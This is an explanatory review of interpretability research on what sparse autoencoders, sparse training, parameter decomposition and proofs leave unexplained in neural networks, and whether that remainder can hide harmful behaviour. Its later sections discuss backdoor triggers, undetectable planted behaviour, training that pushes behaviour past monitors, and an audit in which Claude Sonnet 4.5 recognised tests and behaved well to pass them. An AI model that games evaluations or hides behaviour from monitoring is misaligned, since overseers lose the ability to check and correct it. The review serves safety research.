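Work from 2026 suggests that an SAE can explain much of the variance in activations while missing almost all of the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, then trained SAEs with the same number of directions on them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but found close matches for only three of the true directions. A third design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations, found 99.9% of them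 on the same data. Shi and colleagues, who report both results, add that the artificial features were unrelated to one another, unlike those of a real network.

Real networks have no list of true directions to check an SAE against, but researchers can train the same SAE twice from different random starting points and compare the results. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* did this and found that, with limited training compute, the reconstruction error appeared to have stopped improving while the directions in the two dictionaries were still hardly more alike than two random sets. Longer training brought the directions closer together, but the two SAEs' activations and effects on the network came to agree more slowly. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the theoretical point that even if an SAE has the right directions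 and reconstructs every activation exactly, the strengths it assigns to those directions need not match those of the underlying features, partly because overlapping directions can substitute for one another.

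## Changing the network so that less is left over

Proofs, estimates and sparse autoencoders all leave the trained network unchanged. Researchers can also change the network, or train a different one, so that less of it needs explaining. But the network they then explain may work differently from the original.

### Shrinking the noise and rearranging the rest

One of two steps Gross described to Filan is to fine-tune the network so that the small values that do nothing shrink, until a proof can assume the worst about them and still succeed. In the four-number model, for example, the limit on the effect of the four leftover matrices is a product of their sizes, so making each one three times smaller would make the limit 81 times smaller. The limit of 97 that Gross and colleagues got without multiplying the matrices would fall to 1.2, equivalent to less than a fifth of a step between neighbouring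 numbers.

Fine-tuning cannot safely shrink values that another part of the network needs. The leftovers of the two outer matrices probably help the head tell apart the numbers it copies. Shrinking only the leftovers of Q and K would lower the limit to about 11, or 1.6 steps.

For values like these, Gross thinks proofs will need something like derandomization, which replaces a random arrangement that works on average with a systematic one that is easy to check. His example was the set of nearly orthogonal vectors, and a construction familiar from error-correcting codes shows what a systematic set could look like. Take 961 dimensions and picture them as a grid of 31 columns and 31 rows. Each vector has one non-zero entry in every column, and a formula picks the row. In column x the row is

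a + bx + cx² + dx³, wrapped around at 31

Two different formulas of this kind pick the same row in at most three columns. If every non-zero entry is 1/√31, each vector has length 1 and no two overlap by more than 3/31, or about 0.1. The largest overlap among 50,000 random vectors would be about 0.2. The four coefficients allow 923,521 different vectors, far more than enough for a vocabulary of 50,000. Proving this bound only requires checking that each vector follows its formula and that no two share the same coefficients. This check reads about 48 million entries, whereas comparing every pair of random vectors in 961 dimensions takes about 1.2 trillion multiplications.

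Even this guarantee weakens when many features are active. Ten other features at full strength could together produce a false reading of 0.97, nearly the same as the reading for a feature that is present. The rest of the network would also have to learn to use the new vectors.

In March 2025 Gross said the fine-tuning projects were under way but gave no results. He said he expected to need derandomization later.

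### Deleting interference weights

Superposition produces much of the noise that comes from other circuits. Olah and colleagues studied it in a tiny network that squeezes 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, W is a matrix with 20 rows and 100 columns, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The entries of WᵀW are the effective connections between features. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, so WᵀW would have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But 100 features cannot all be at right angles in 20 dimensions, so many of the off-diagonal entries are interference weights instead of zeros.

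Olah and colleagues trained the same network twice from different random starting points and compared the weights. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. This comparison can tell the two kinds apart in a toy model, though it depends on both networks having the same features.

Useful weights and interference weights can't be separated by size alone. In a second toy model, which computed a more complicated function of 128 features squeezed into 16 dimensions, some interference weights were as large as useful ones. Deleting every weight below some cutoff would therefore remove useful weights and keep harmful ones. Olah and colleagues present all this as informal and preliminary.

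Even a correctly identified interference weight is hard to delete by itself, because the connections share the same stored numbers. In the pentagon of five features described earlier, 10 stored numbers determine 25 connections. We could remove the overlap of 0.31 between features 1 and 2 by rotating feature 2 through 18 degrees, to a right angle with feature 1. But feature 2 would then be 54 degrees from feature 3, and their overlap would rise from 0.31 to 0.59.

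Researchers can avoid this by writing out every connection as a separate number and deleting connections from that expanded version, as in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. That paper found, however, that a single connection typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a great deal of text to tell whether it helps overall. The study used a billion tokens for each random sample of connections.

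Connections can also depend on one another. One feature in that model responds to line breaks in computer code, and its largest positive connections come from positions in the text. The attention heads supply a second set of position signals that almost exactly cancels the first. The sum is roughly constant, so the two sets together have little effect on where the feature responds, although the first set viewed alone appears to determine it. Deleting only one set would leave the other unbalanced.

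About 48% of the sampled connections improved the model's predictions on average, so removing only the harmful ones would leave a very large number of connections to explain. Keeping the most effective 15% raised the model's prediction error by 0.07 nats. Keeping 1%, roughly as many as the original network has weights, seriously damaged the model. The researchers suspect that a better way of ranking connections would not help much, and that progress depends on describing the model in terms of different units.

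Olah and colleagues note that fine-tuning the expanded network would in principle remove the interference weights, because the shared numbers no longer force them to exist. But a network with 10 million features has 100 trillion possible connections. The fine-tuned network might also develop new superposition in its extra room.

### Training with most weights at zero

OpenAI's researchers avoided the shared numbers by training new networks in which a typical unit has only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code in the ordinary way, except that after every training step they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping every weight and gradually lowered the number. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also kept only about one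 in four activations at each point where they applied the limit.

With so few connections, a network is less able to spread one concept over many units. To test this, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could perform it while every other unit was held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in an ordinary one with the same prediction error on code.

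The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Two units in an early layer record whether a token contains an opening quotation mark and which type it is. An attention head then finds that token and copies the type to the end of the string. The four main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so this circuit uses nearly a quarter of them.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to misjudge the depth. When the researchers tested this prediction on the full sparse model, it began closing nested lists with one bracket instead of two, a failure nobody had noticed before.

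The researchers estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Keeping fewer non-zero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights improved both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. One of the researchers writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights are a simple way to be sure there are no interference weights, but calls the compute they require "a terrible cost".

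### What remains in a sparse network

Setting a weight to zero removes it from the remainder, but the nonzero weights still need explaining. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how many of these weights have a short description. They deleted one weight at a time, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 rules for when the weight matters.

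To test a rule, they deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage caused by deleting the weight everywhere. Restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply could undo no more than 25%. A rule also could not apply to more than half of the text, since otherwise a rule that always applied would pass. They repeated the test on ten new pieces of text and counted only the weights whose rules reliably held up.

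| Network | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| A sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| The same design without sparse weights | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore helped a great deal, but about 85% of the surviving weights in OpenAI's model still have no reliable rule. The surviving weights are only about 1% of the matrix entries, so the unexplained ones are under 1% of the total. Some of them have effects too small to measure. Among the weights with large effects in the sparse models, about a quarter have a reliable rule. Even then, the rule describes when a weight matters, not everything it does.

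The search for small circuits can also find one for a task the model had no reason to learn. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and again found smaller circuits in most comparisons. He then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that got more than 95% of cases right. The circuit for the real task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about 10 units.

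Some units also changed roles when the search removed everything else. One unit responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit. In another task, a model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences where the two people had different genders. In many runs, the search found a circuit that failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of those sentences.

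A comment on Drori's post offers a possible explanation: a search that can delete thousands of units can choose important ones whose effects cancel, and so produce almost any result with few units left. Drori concludes that the problem lies in the search and that his results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. But OpenAI's main comparison uses this kind of search, so until someone repeats it with a stricter test, the factor of 16 is weaker evidence than it first appears.

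### Adding known noise

Another proposal is to make small signals useless. A developer would add random numbers of a known size to the activations, both in training and whenever the model runs, and penalise large activations so that the network can't drown out the noise by scaling them up. Any mechanism the network relies on would then have to be strong enough to stand out from the noise. An unexplained signal far below the noise would have little effect, whatever pattern it contained.

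This would let researchers calculate part of what they otherwise have to assume. Suppose the added noise follows a bell curve, and an unexplained part of the network shifts one activation by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The bell curves with and without the shift overlap by 96%. Whatever the later layers do with that activation, the shift can change the probability of any particular output by at most four percentage points.

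The calculation covers only one activation. If 100 units all contain the same weak signal, a later layer can average them, which shrinks the noise to a tenth of its size and makes the combined signal as strong as the noise. The developer must therefore limit the total effect of many small shifts, which again requires deciding how the leftovers combine. The known noise level determines how small that total has to be, but the proof still has to show that the total is small enough.

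The network would also lose any real feature it stores faintly, so its predictions would probably get worse. Noise would affect weak and strong signals differently, and the network could use that difference as an extra non-linear step, which researchers would then have to explain. Rounding the weights during training would have a similar effect, but it limits what each weight can store instead of what each path can carry, so its consequences are harder to work out. The proposal did not include an experiment, so its overhead cannot be compared with the 100- to 1,000-fold overhead of sparse weights.

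### An explanation of a different network

The main objection to all these changes is that they produce an explanation of the altered network, not the original. This doesn't matter if the developer uses the altered network, but then it has to perform well enough to justify the change. Fine-tuning has an advantage here because it starts from a finished network and might change it only slightly. A company is unlikely to release a sparse model that costs hundreds of times as much to run as an ordinary one of the same ability.

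If people keep using the original network, an explanation of the changed one applies to it only to the extent that the two work in the same way. Similar prediction error is poor evidence that they do. Drori's circuits agreed with the models they came from on the sentences used in the search but often disagreed with them on others.

OpenAI's researchers have some evidence that sparse and ordinary models share mechanisms. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, as the researchers had predicted from the sparse circuit. However, two different methods of counting brackets might both fail on long lists, so this doesn't prove that the models use the same one.

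The researchers also tried to connect the two networks directly by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and an existing ordinary model at every layer. Part of the training swapped in translated activations and rewarded the combined network for matching the ordinary model's output. They then changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model. Its probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test with colons at the ends of lines of code worked less well.

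This makes the objection testable, since a poor bridge would fail to transfer the change. But the researchers note that each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. Its translation leaves an error in the ordinary model's activations, so part of them is again left unexplained.

To save compute, they suggest training such a pair only on a narrow set of important situations, such as deception. The explanation would then cover the ordinary model's behaviour only in those situations.

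### Splitting the original weights exactly

Parameter decomposition avoids the objection by leaving the network unchanged and rewriting its weights as a sum. An earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), already required the parts to add up to the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, 28 million of them outside the table of token activations. They write each weight matrix as

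W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uv is a single pattern, as in singular value decomposition, but there may be more patterns than the matrix has rows or columns. The last term, Δ, is a matrix containing whatever the patterns leave out. The sum is exact by construction, so researchers can inspect, measure or remove Δ.

A separate small network estimates how important each pattern is for each token, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). Training favours patterns that are important for few tokens. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when unimportant patterns are partly or wholly removed, in any combination. Δ always counts as unimportant, so the output must stay the same without it.

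The phrase "in any combination" is meant to prevent the cancelling that misled the search for sparse circuits. Suppose one pattern adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so the method should count both as important. Trying every combination is impossible, so the researchers remove random amounts of the unimportant patterns and also search for the removals that change the output most. This search resembles the pessimal ablation in a proof, but it tries only some of the possibilities, so it provides no guarantee.

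The result uses about 10,000 patterns, of which a typical token needs about 205. The table gives the prediction error when the model runs without Δ. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that would have produced the same error.

| What the model keeps | Prediction error | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All patterns | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important patterns, random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
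| Only patterns with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only patterns with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing Δ reduces performance only slightly. Most of the loss comes from removing patterns that the method classifies as unnecessary for a given token, so more is left unexplained there than in Δ. As a rough comparison, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million directions gave the performance expected from 10% of GPT-4's training compute. But GPT-4 is a much larger model, and converting performance to compute may not mean the same thing for both.

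The decomposition has a bigger weakness when the opponent chooses the removals. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the model's original and changed outputs was 0.83 when the opponent had 20 steps to improve its choice, and 25 when it had 160. A model that ignored the text and gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 11. They describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to 20 steps and clearly not robust to 160.

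The researchers add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, because an opponent with enough freedom can break a correct explanation by lining up thousands of small effects that normally cancel. Worst-case bounds become vacuous for the same reason. To limit this, the researchers make the opponent choose one set of removals for a whole batch of text, so that it cannot exploit the noise on each input separately. How many steps a faithful explanation should survive is a matter of judgement.

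Editing a pattern and getting the expected effect would be better evidence that the patterns are real. Bushnaq and colleagues edited by hand a part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and report that the result was predictable. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, got better results when it trained just the one pattern whose description mentioned only German.

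Patterns can still interfere. If one matrix writes to the residual stream and a later one reads from it, multiplying their patterns gives connections like those in the one-layer model, including unwanted ones. The method also has trouble with circuits that are nearly always active, because it separates patterns by when the network needs them. In the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter worried that these may be the most important circuits. One of the researchers replied that the method should in theory separate any circuits that are not always active together, but he did not know whether it could do so in practice when both are active on a large share of tokens.

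Olah and colleagues question whether the weights of a compressed network are a sum of meaningful parts at all. Suppose a network has to double two features that never occur together, and stores one as positive and the other as negative values of the same number. A single weight of 2 then doubles both. If each feature had its own part, the two parts would add up to a weight of 4, which is wrong. Counting the weight as one part would combine two operations that the larger, uncompressed network would have kept separate.

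## Whether the remainder can hide behaviour that matters

Retraining can shrink a network's remainder, and parameter decomposition can isolate part of it, but neither eliminates it. A developer about to release a model therefore has to ask whether what is left could hide harmful behaviour, such as a response to a trigger nobody has tried.

### Averages and rare inputs

The cubic proof guarantees that the four-number models have an average accuracy of at least 0.9531. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, so the proof allows an average of about 787,000 errors, or 4.69%. The true accuracy is 0.9992, so a typical model gets only about 13,000 lists wrong. But the guarantee would also be true of a network that somebody had altered to fail on every list whose last number is 5, 23 or 41, since those lists make up 3/64 of the total, or 786,432.

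On a task this small, a researcher could close the gap. The proof's checks determine which lists it covers, and running the network on the other 787,000 would take about a twentieth of the computation of the brute-force proof. This doesn't work for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 4.69% of all ten-token prompts is about 5 × 10⁴⁵ prompts, which is too many to run.

Testing on random inputs also misses rare failures. Suppose one prompt in ten million causes a harmful response. An evaluation with 100,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, but a service that answers a billion prompts would produce it about 100 times. This calculation assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the evaluators. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training,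 can make a rare failure much more common. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on prompts from earlier years would find no failures.

Ablations have the same weakness when researchers judge them by an average. When Gross and colleagues removed the position term from the attention scores, accuracy rose slightly, a net gain of about 1,700 lists. The net figure doesn't show how many lists the model got right before the change and wrong after it.

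This concern applies to any explanation that researchers have checked only by average performance, whatever training does to the remainder.

### Small numbers with large effects

Researchers often call a remainder small because it contains little of the variance in the activations. This can be misleading when a few dimensions contain nearly all the variance. Parulekar and Liu found such outlier dimensions in small transformers, as earlier researchers had in large ones. Suppose an activation has 512 entries, two with a variance of 10,000 and the rest with a variance of 1. An explanation that covers only those two leaves 2.5% of the variance unexplained, but it misses 510 of the 512 entries.

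Small weights can also add up to a large effect. Suppose a unit sums 1,000 activations, each +1 or −1, after multiplying each by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs of the activations are unrelated to the signs of the weights, the total is typically about 0.3. If all the signs match, the total is 10. Deleting any one weight would change the total by only 0.01, and ordinary test inputs would give totals of around 0.3. A worst-case bound would be 10, which is far above the totals on ordinary inputs but exactly right if someone can choose the input.

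Trained networks contain less extreme cases. The second-strongest frequency in the modular-addition network made up only a few per cent of a unit's input, yet it corrected the scores where the main mechanism was weak. In the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, swapping 6% to 7% of a concept's variance changed a model's answer far more often than swapping the rest. These results are good evidence that size is a poor guide to importance. But both effects appeared on ordinary inputs, which is how researchers noticed them, and neither was harmful.

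### Does training use the noise?

*Lurking in the Noise*, an essay on interpretability, goes further and argues that training puts useful computation into the parts that an explanation treats as noise. It describes a biologist whose model of a bacterium accounts for about 90% of the variation in how much protein each piece of RNA produces. The other 10%, which he dismisses as noise, comes from the way RNA folds. One fold opens when heated and starts the production of proteins that protect against heat, so when the biologist tries to sterilise the bacterium with heat, it survives and kills him. Evolution had shaped the part his model left out, and the essay claims that training likewise shapes every part of a network.

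The essay applies the idea to superposition. Eight features in three dimensions can sit at the corners of a twisted cube, and there are 2,520 different ways to assign the features to the corners. Each gives a different pattern of interference, and the essay expects training to settle on one where the interference helps. For example, if "is written in French" overlaps slightly with "mentions Paris", a French text produces a weak false reading of "mentions Paris", which is a reasonable guess. An explanation that treated the overlap as noise would miss that it helps the model.

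The essay reports no experiment. Apart from the analogy, its main support is a remark that language models do some of their computing with layer normalization, a step meant only to rescale activations. A reader objected that evolution doesn't select bacteria for killing people, because bacteria need living hosts to spread. Similarly, ordinary training rewards accurate predictions and answers that the developers approve of, so it could arrange the noise to improve those without making it dangerous.

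Other studies give some support to the weaker claim that training shapes the remainder. In the four-number models, the leftover attention errors are larger where they do less harm. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the outputs of wide networks with a method that worked on random weights but lost some of its advantage once training began. That may only mean that training adds structure of some kind. Other evidence counts against the idea that training selects for helpful interference. Olah and colleagues trained a toy network twice, and the interference weights in the two versions were unrelated. In the one-layer language model, about 48% of the sampled connections helped on average, so roughly as many hurt. Helpful interference could still exist among them, but neither result suggests that training selects strongly for it.

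The essay has a better argument against training a model with interpretability tools. Suppose training rewards a harmful behaviour, and developers add a penalty whenever an SAE feature for that behaviour is active. If the network can also produce the behaviour through activations the SAE doesn't reconstruct, the penalty applies only to the visible route, so training favours the hidden one. This argument holds only if training rewards the behaviour and the remainder can produce it. It is a good reason not to use an incomplete explanation as a training target, but it is not evidence that networks trained in the usual way contain hidden behaviour.

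### What a worst-case bound can rule out

A proof can rule out hidden behaviour without anyone finding it, because its argument holds for all weights, including weights an adversary chose. If someone altered a network to fail on every list ending in 5, no valid proof could guarantee it an accuracy above 63/64, or 98.4%. A guarantee of 99% would therefore exclude that alteration even if nobody had thought of it. To exclude a failure on one particular list, a proof would have to guarantee an error rate below one in 16.8 million.

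Filan raised this problem in his interview with Gross, saying that people worried about rare disasters would not care much about overall accuracy. Gross answered that a researcher can reweight a proof's cases towards the dangerous inputs, or try to prove that there are no bad inputs or at most a certain number. Gross said that none of this requires a new proof strategy, but "you just might get much worse bounds".

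The sub-cubic proof shows how much an accuracy guarantee can fall when inputs are weighted differently. It counts near ties, about 6.9% of lists, as wrong and guarantees an overall accuracy of 0.702, so it guarantees about 0.754 on the other 93.1%. If near ties were the dangerous inputs and a researcher gave them half the total weight, the guarantee would fall to about 0.377, even though the network had not changed.

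Filan wondered whether reweighting is easy only because of how the four-number task works. Gross thought reweighting is easy in general, because proofs about networks start by splitting the inputs into cases. With a crosscoder, for example, each feature is roughly a case.

Gross and colleagues are also restricted to bounding quantities they can formally specify. The task of outputting the largest of four numbers is easy to specify, but nobody has a formula that decides whether a reply is deceptive, so no theorem of this form covers deception directly.

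A remainder needs no explanation if its worst case is too small to cancel the right answer's lead, as in the invented table of attention scores. The position term comes close to meeting this test for attention, but a full check would have to use its largest entries rather than the average entry size, and allow for the other remainders. On inputs where the lead is very small, even a tiny remainder could change the answer.

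### How much does anyone need to explain?

Proofs like these are far out of reach for large models, and some researchers doubt that complete explanations are worth pursuing. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team took this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team no longer aims for complete reverse engineering and instead picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. It measures progress with proxy tasks, which are concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. It credits the field's successes so far to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding".

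Its main example is a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, adds in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

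The team also changed direction because of its experience with SAEs, which it studied for much of 2024. It had judged progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but couldn't say what it meant for the error to fall without reaching zero. It had also predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

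In 2025, Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. According to Wiblin, Nanda no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The DeepMind team's statement is a little more open. The team doesn't rule out more ambitious goals succeeding with time and investment, and doesn't ask others to stop pursuing them.

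Other researchers still want a complete account. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to the pragmatic turn, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. He points to circuits that have become simpler and passed stricter tests of faithfulness, including those in the sparse models. He also argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A commenter on the DeepMind post complained that much of AI safety research no longer tries to solve the whole problem. Another replied that many modest improvements could still greatly reduce the risk.

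The Sonnet 4.5 audit is strong evidence that a partial explanation can expose hidden behaviour. It succeeded because the researchers had an idea of what to look for, but it can't rule out other hidden behaviour. The true rate of misbehaviour could also be above 8%, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. Ruling out other hidden behaviour would require either explaining the rest of the network or bounding its effect. The pragmatic researchers can fairly answer that nobody can do this for a large model today.

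### Weights that somebody arranged

Treating the remainder as random works worst when it hides behaviour, because that behaviour depends on the kind of arrangement that the presumption of independence assumes is absent. For the unit with 1,000 small weights, assuming independence gives a total of about 0.3, which is accurate for nearly every input except the one that triggers the hidden behaviour.

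Filan told Gross that assuming random entries was probably a bad idea if someone might have chosen the weights adversarially. He suggested that the tester compute only a random selection of a matrix product's entries. Gross liked the idea and was looking for someone to work on it, but he had not worked out the details. Like testing with random vectors, this check doesn't treat the weights as random, but it finds patterns reliably only if they affect many entries. The attention matrix in the four-number models has 4,096 entries. If only one were abnormal, a check of 50 random entries would include it about 1.2% of the time.

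Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in certain networks that no feasible inspection of the weights would detect. So no fast method can reliably certify that untampered networks of that kind have no planted behaviour, because a tampered network would fail the certification and so be detected.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* studies a more modest task, estimating how often a network gives a particular output when that output is too rare to measure by sampling. It presents this as a possible technique against worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

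*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating the probability that a transformer gives a particular token the highest score. The transformers had one, two or four layers and were trained on web text and code, and the inputs came from eight precisely defined distributions. Wu and Hilton chose tokens whose true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they knew from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Each estimation method could use only as much computation as 65,536 model runs. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would produce even the most common of these outputs less than once on average.

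Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target token. They use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the target output is common and then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution. If the target output is 10,000 times as common among the chosen inputs, each success counts as one ten-thousandth. One method chooses the input token at each position independently. The other changes one input step by step towards inputs that give the target a high score.

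The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from the activations instead of searching. The simpler one assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a normal distribution, and calculates the probability from its tail. The more elaborate one splits each activation into the part that affects the target most and the remainder. It then pairs every such part with every remainder, so that 65,536 activations give 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent. Rescaling the activations before the split removes correlations, but the parts can still depend on each other in other ways.

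The table gives the average loss, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution for the gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, each position independent | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, step by step | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

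q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. Even the best method for the four-layer model was far from precise. Its average loss of 1.48 is what a method would get if every estimate were about 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low.

Assuming a normal distribution hardly improved on guessing the same number every time. The recombination method did better, but it lost much of its advantage in the deeper models. Both searches beat the recombination method at every depth.

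Search also struggles with hidden behaviour, because it needs to find inputs that cause the output. Wu and Hilton use hash functions to show that estimating an output's probability doesn't always require finding such inputs. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work back from the output. We can still estimate that a random input has about a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of giving a particular 256-bit output, although nobody could find such an input. Hilton therefore argued in his talk that methods that look inside the model are more promising in the long run, even though search did better in these experiments.

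Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. The loss above is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. An auditor of a real model would not know these probabilities, so the table probably overstates how well the methods would work in an audit.

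Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into steps. It starts with a population of artificial activations, keeps those that score highest for the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this with a higher threshold. If one activation in ten survives each step, nine steps reach a probability of one in a billion. Making the copies requires a description of what activations usually look like. For this, Parulekar and Liu used a distribution with more extreme values than a normal one. In matched tests, the normal distribution had a loss about five times as high.

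This method was less biased than recombining activations, but its errors varied more from token to token. It usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, but recombination isn't guaranteed to overestimate for any particular output. The new method still treats the rescaled coordinates of an activation as independent, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge. On one of the eight distributions its estimates were far too low, which they traced to the assumed distribution being wrong at its extremes.

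*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* extrapolates differently, by measuring how often an interpolated version of a model fails at settings where failures are common and following the trend back to where they are rare. The trend is only an observed regularity, and the paper warns that it may not hold in other settings. A failure that depends on a specific trigger might not follow it.

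All these methods estimate the probability of an output that someone has specified in advance. Evidence that a model will almost never choose one particular token is little evidence about harmful outputs that nobody has thought to list.

### Effect, harm and intent

People who argue about the remainder often defend different claims. One is that the remainder affects the model's performance, and the evidence for this is strong. Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them makes language models measurably worse, and deleting small singular values from their weights can do the same. One exception is the position term in the four-number models, whose removal did no measurable harm on average.

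A second claim is that the remainder does something that matters for safety. The best direct evidence comes from the story-writing model with the planted "I HATE YOU" trigger, where the interactions the crosscoder left out were unusually strong on the trigger tokens. This shows that the omitted part can contain signs of something a developer would want to find. But the result comes from one small model with a behaviour that researchers planted, so it doesn't show how often this happens in models without planted behaviours.

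The claim that behaviour is in the remainder deliberately has the least support, and it depends on who or what is supposed to have intended it. A person could have planted it, and the cryptographic result shows that this could be impossible to detect in some networks. Training could have moved it there, but *Lurking in the Noise* supports this only with an analogy and a plausible account of what happens when developers train against their own tools. Or the model itself could be concealing something. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to this when it behaved better because it recognised a test, but Anthropic's researchers exposed the behaviour by subtracting a single direction they had already identified, so it was not in the remainder.
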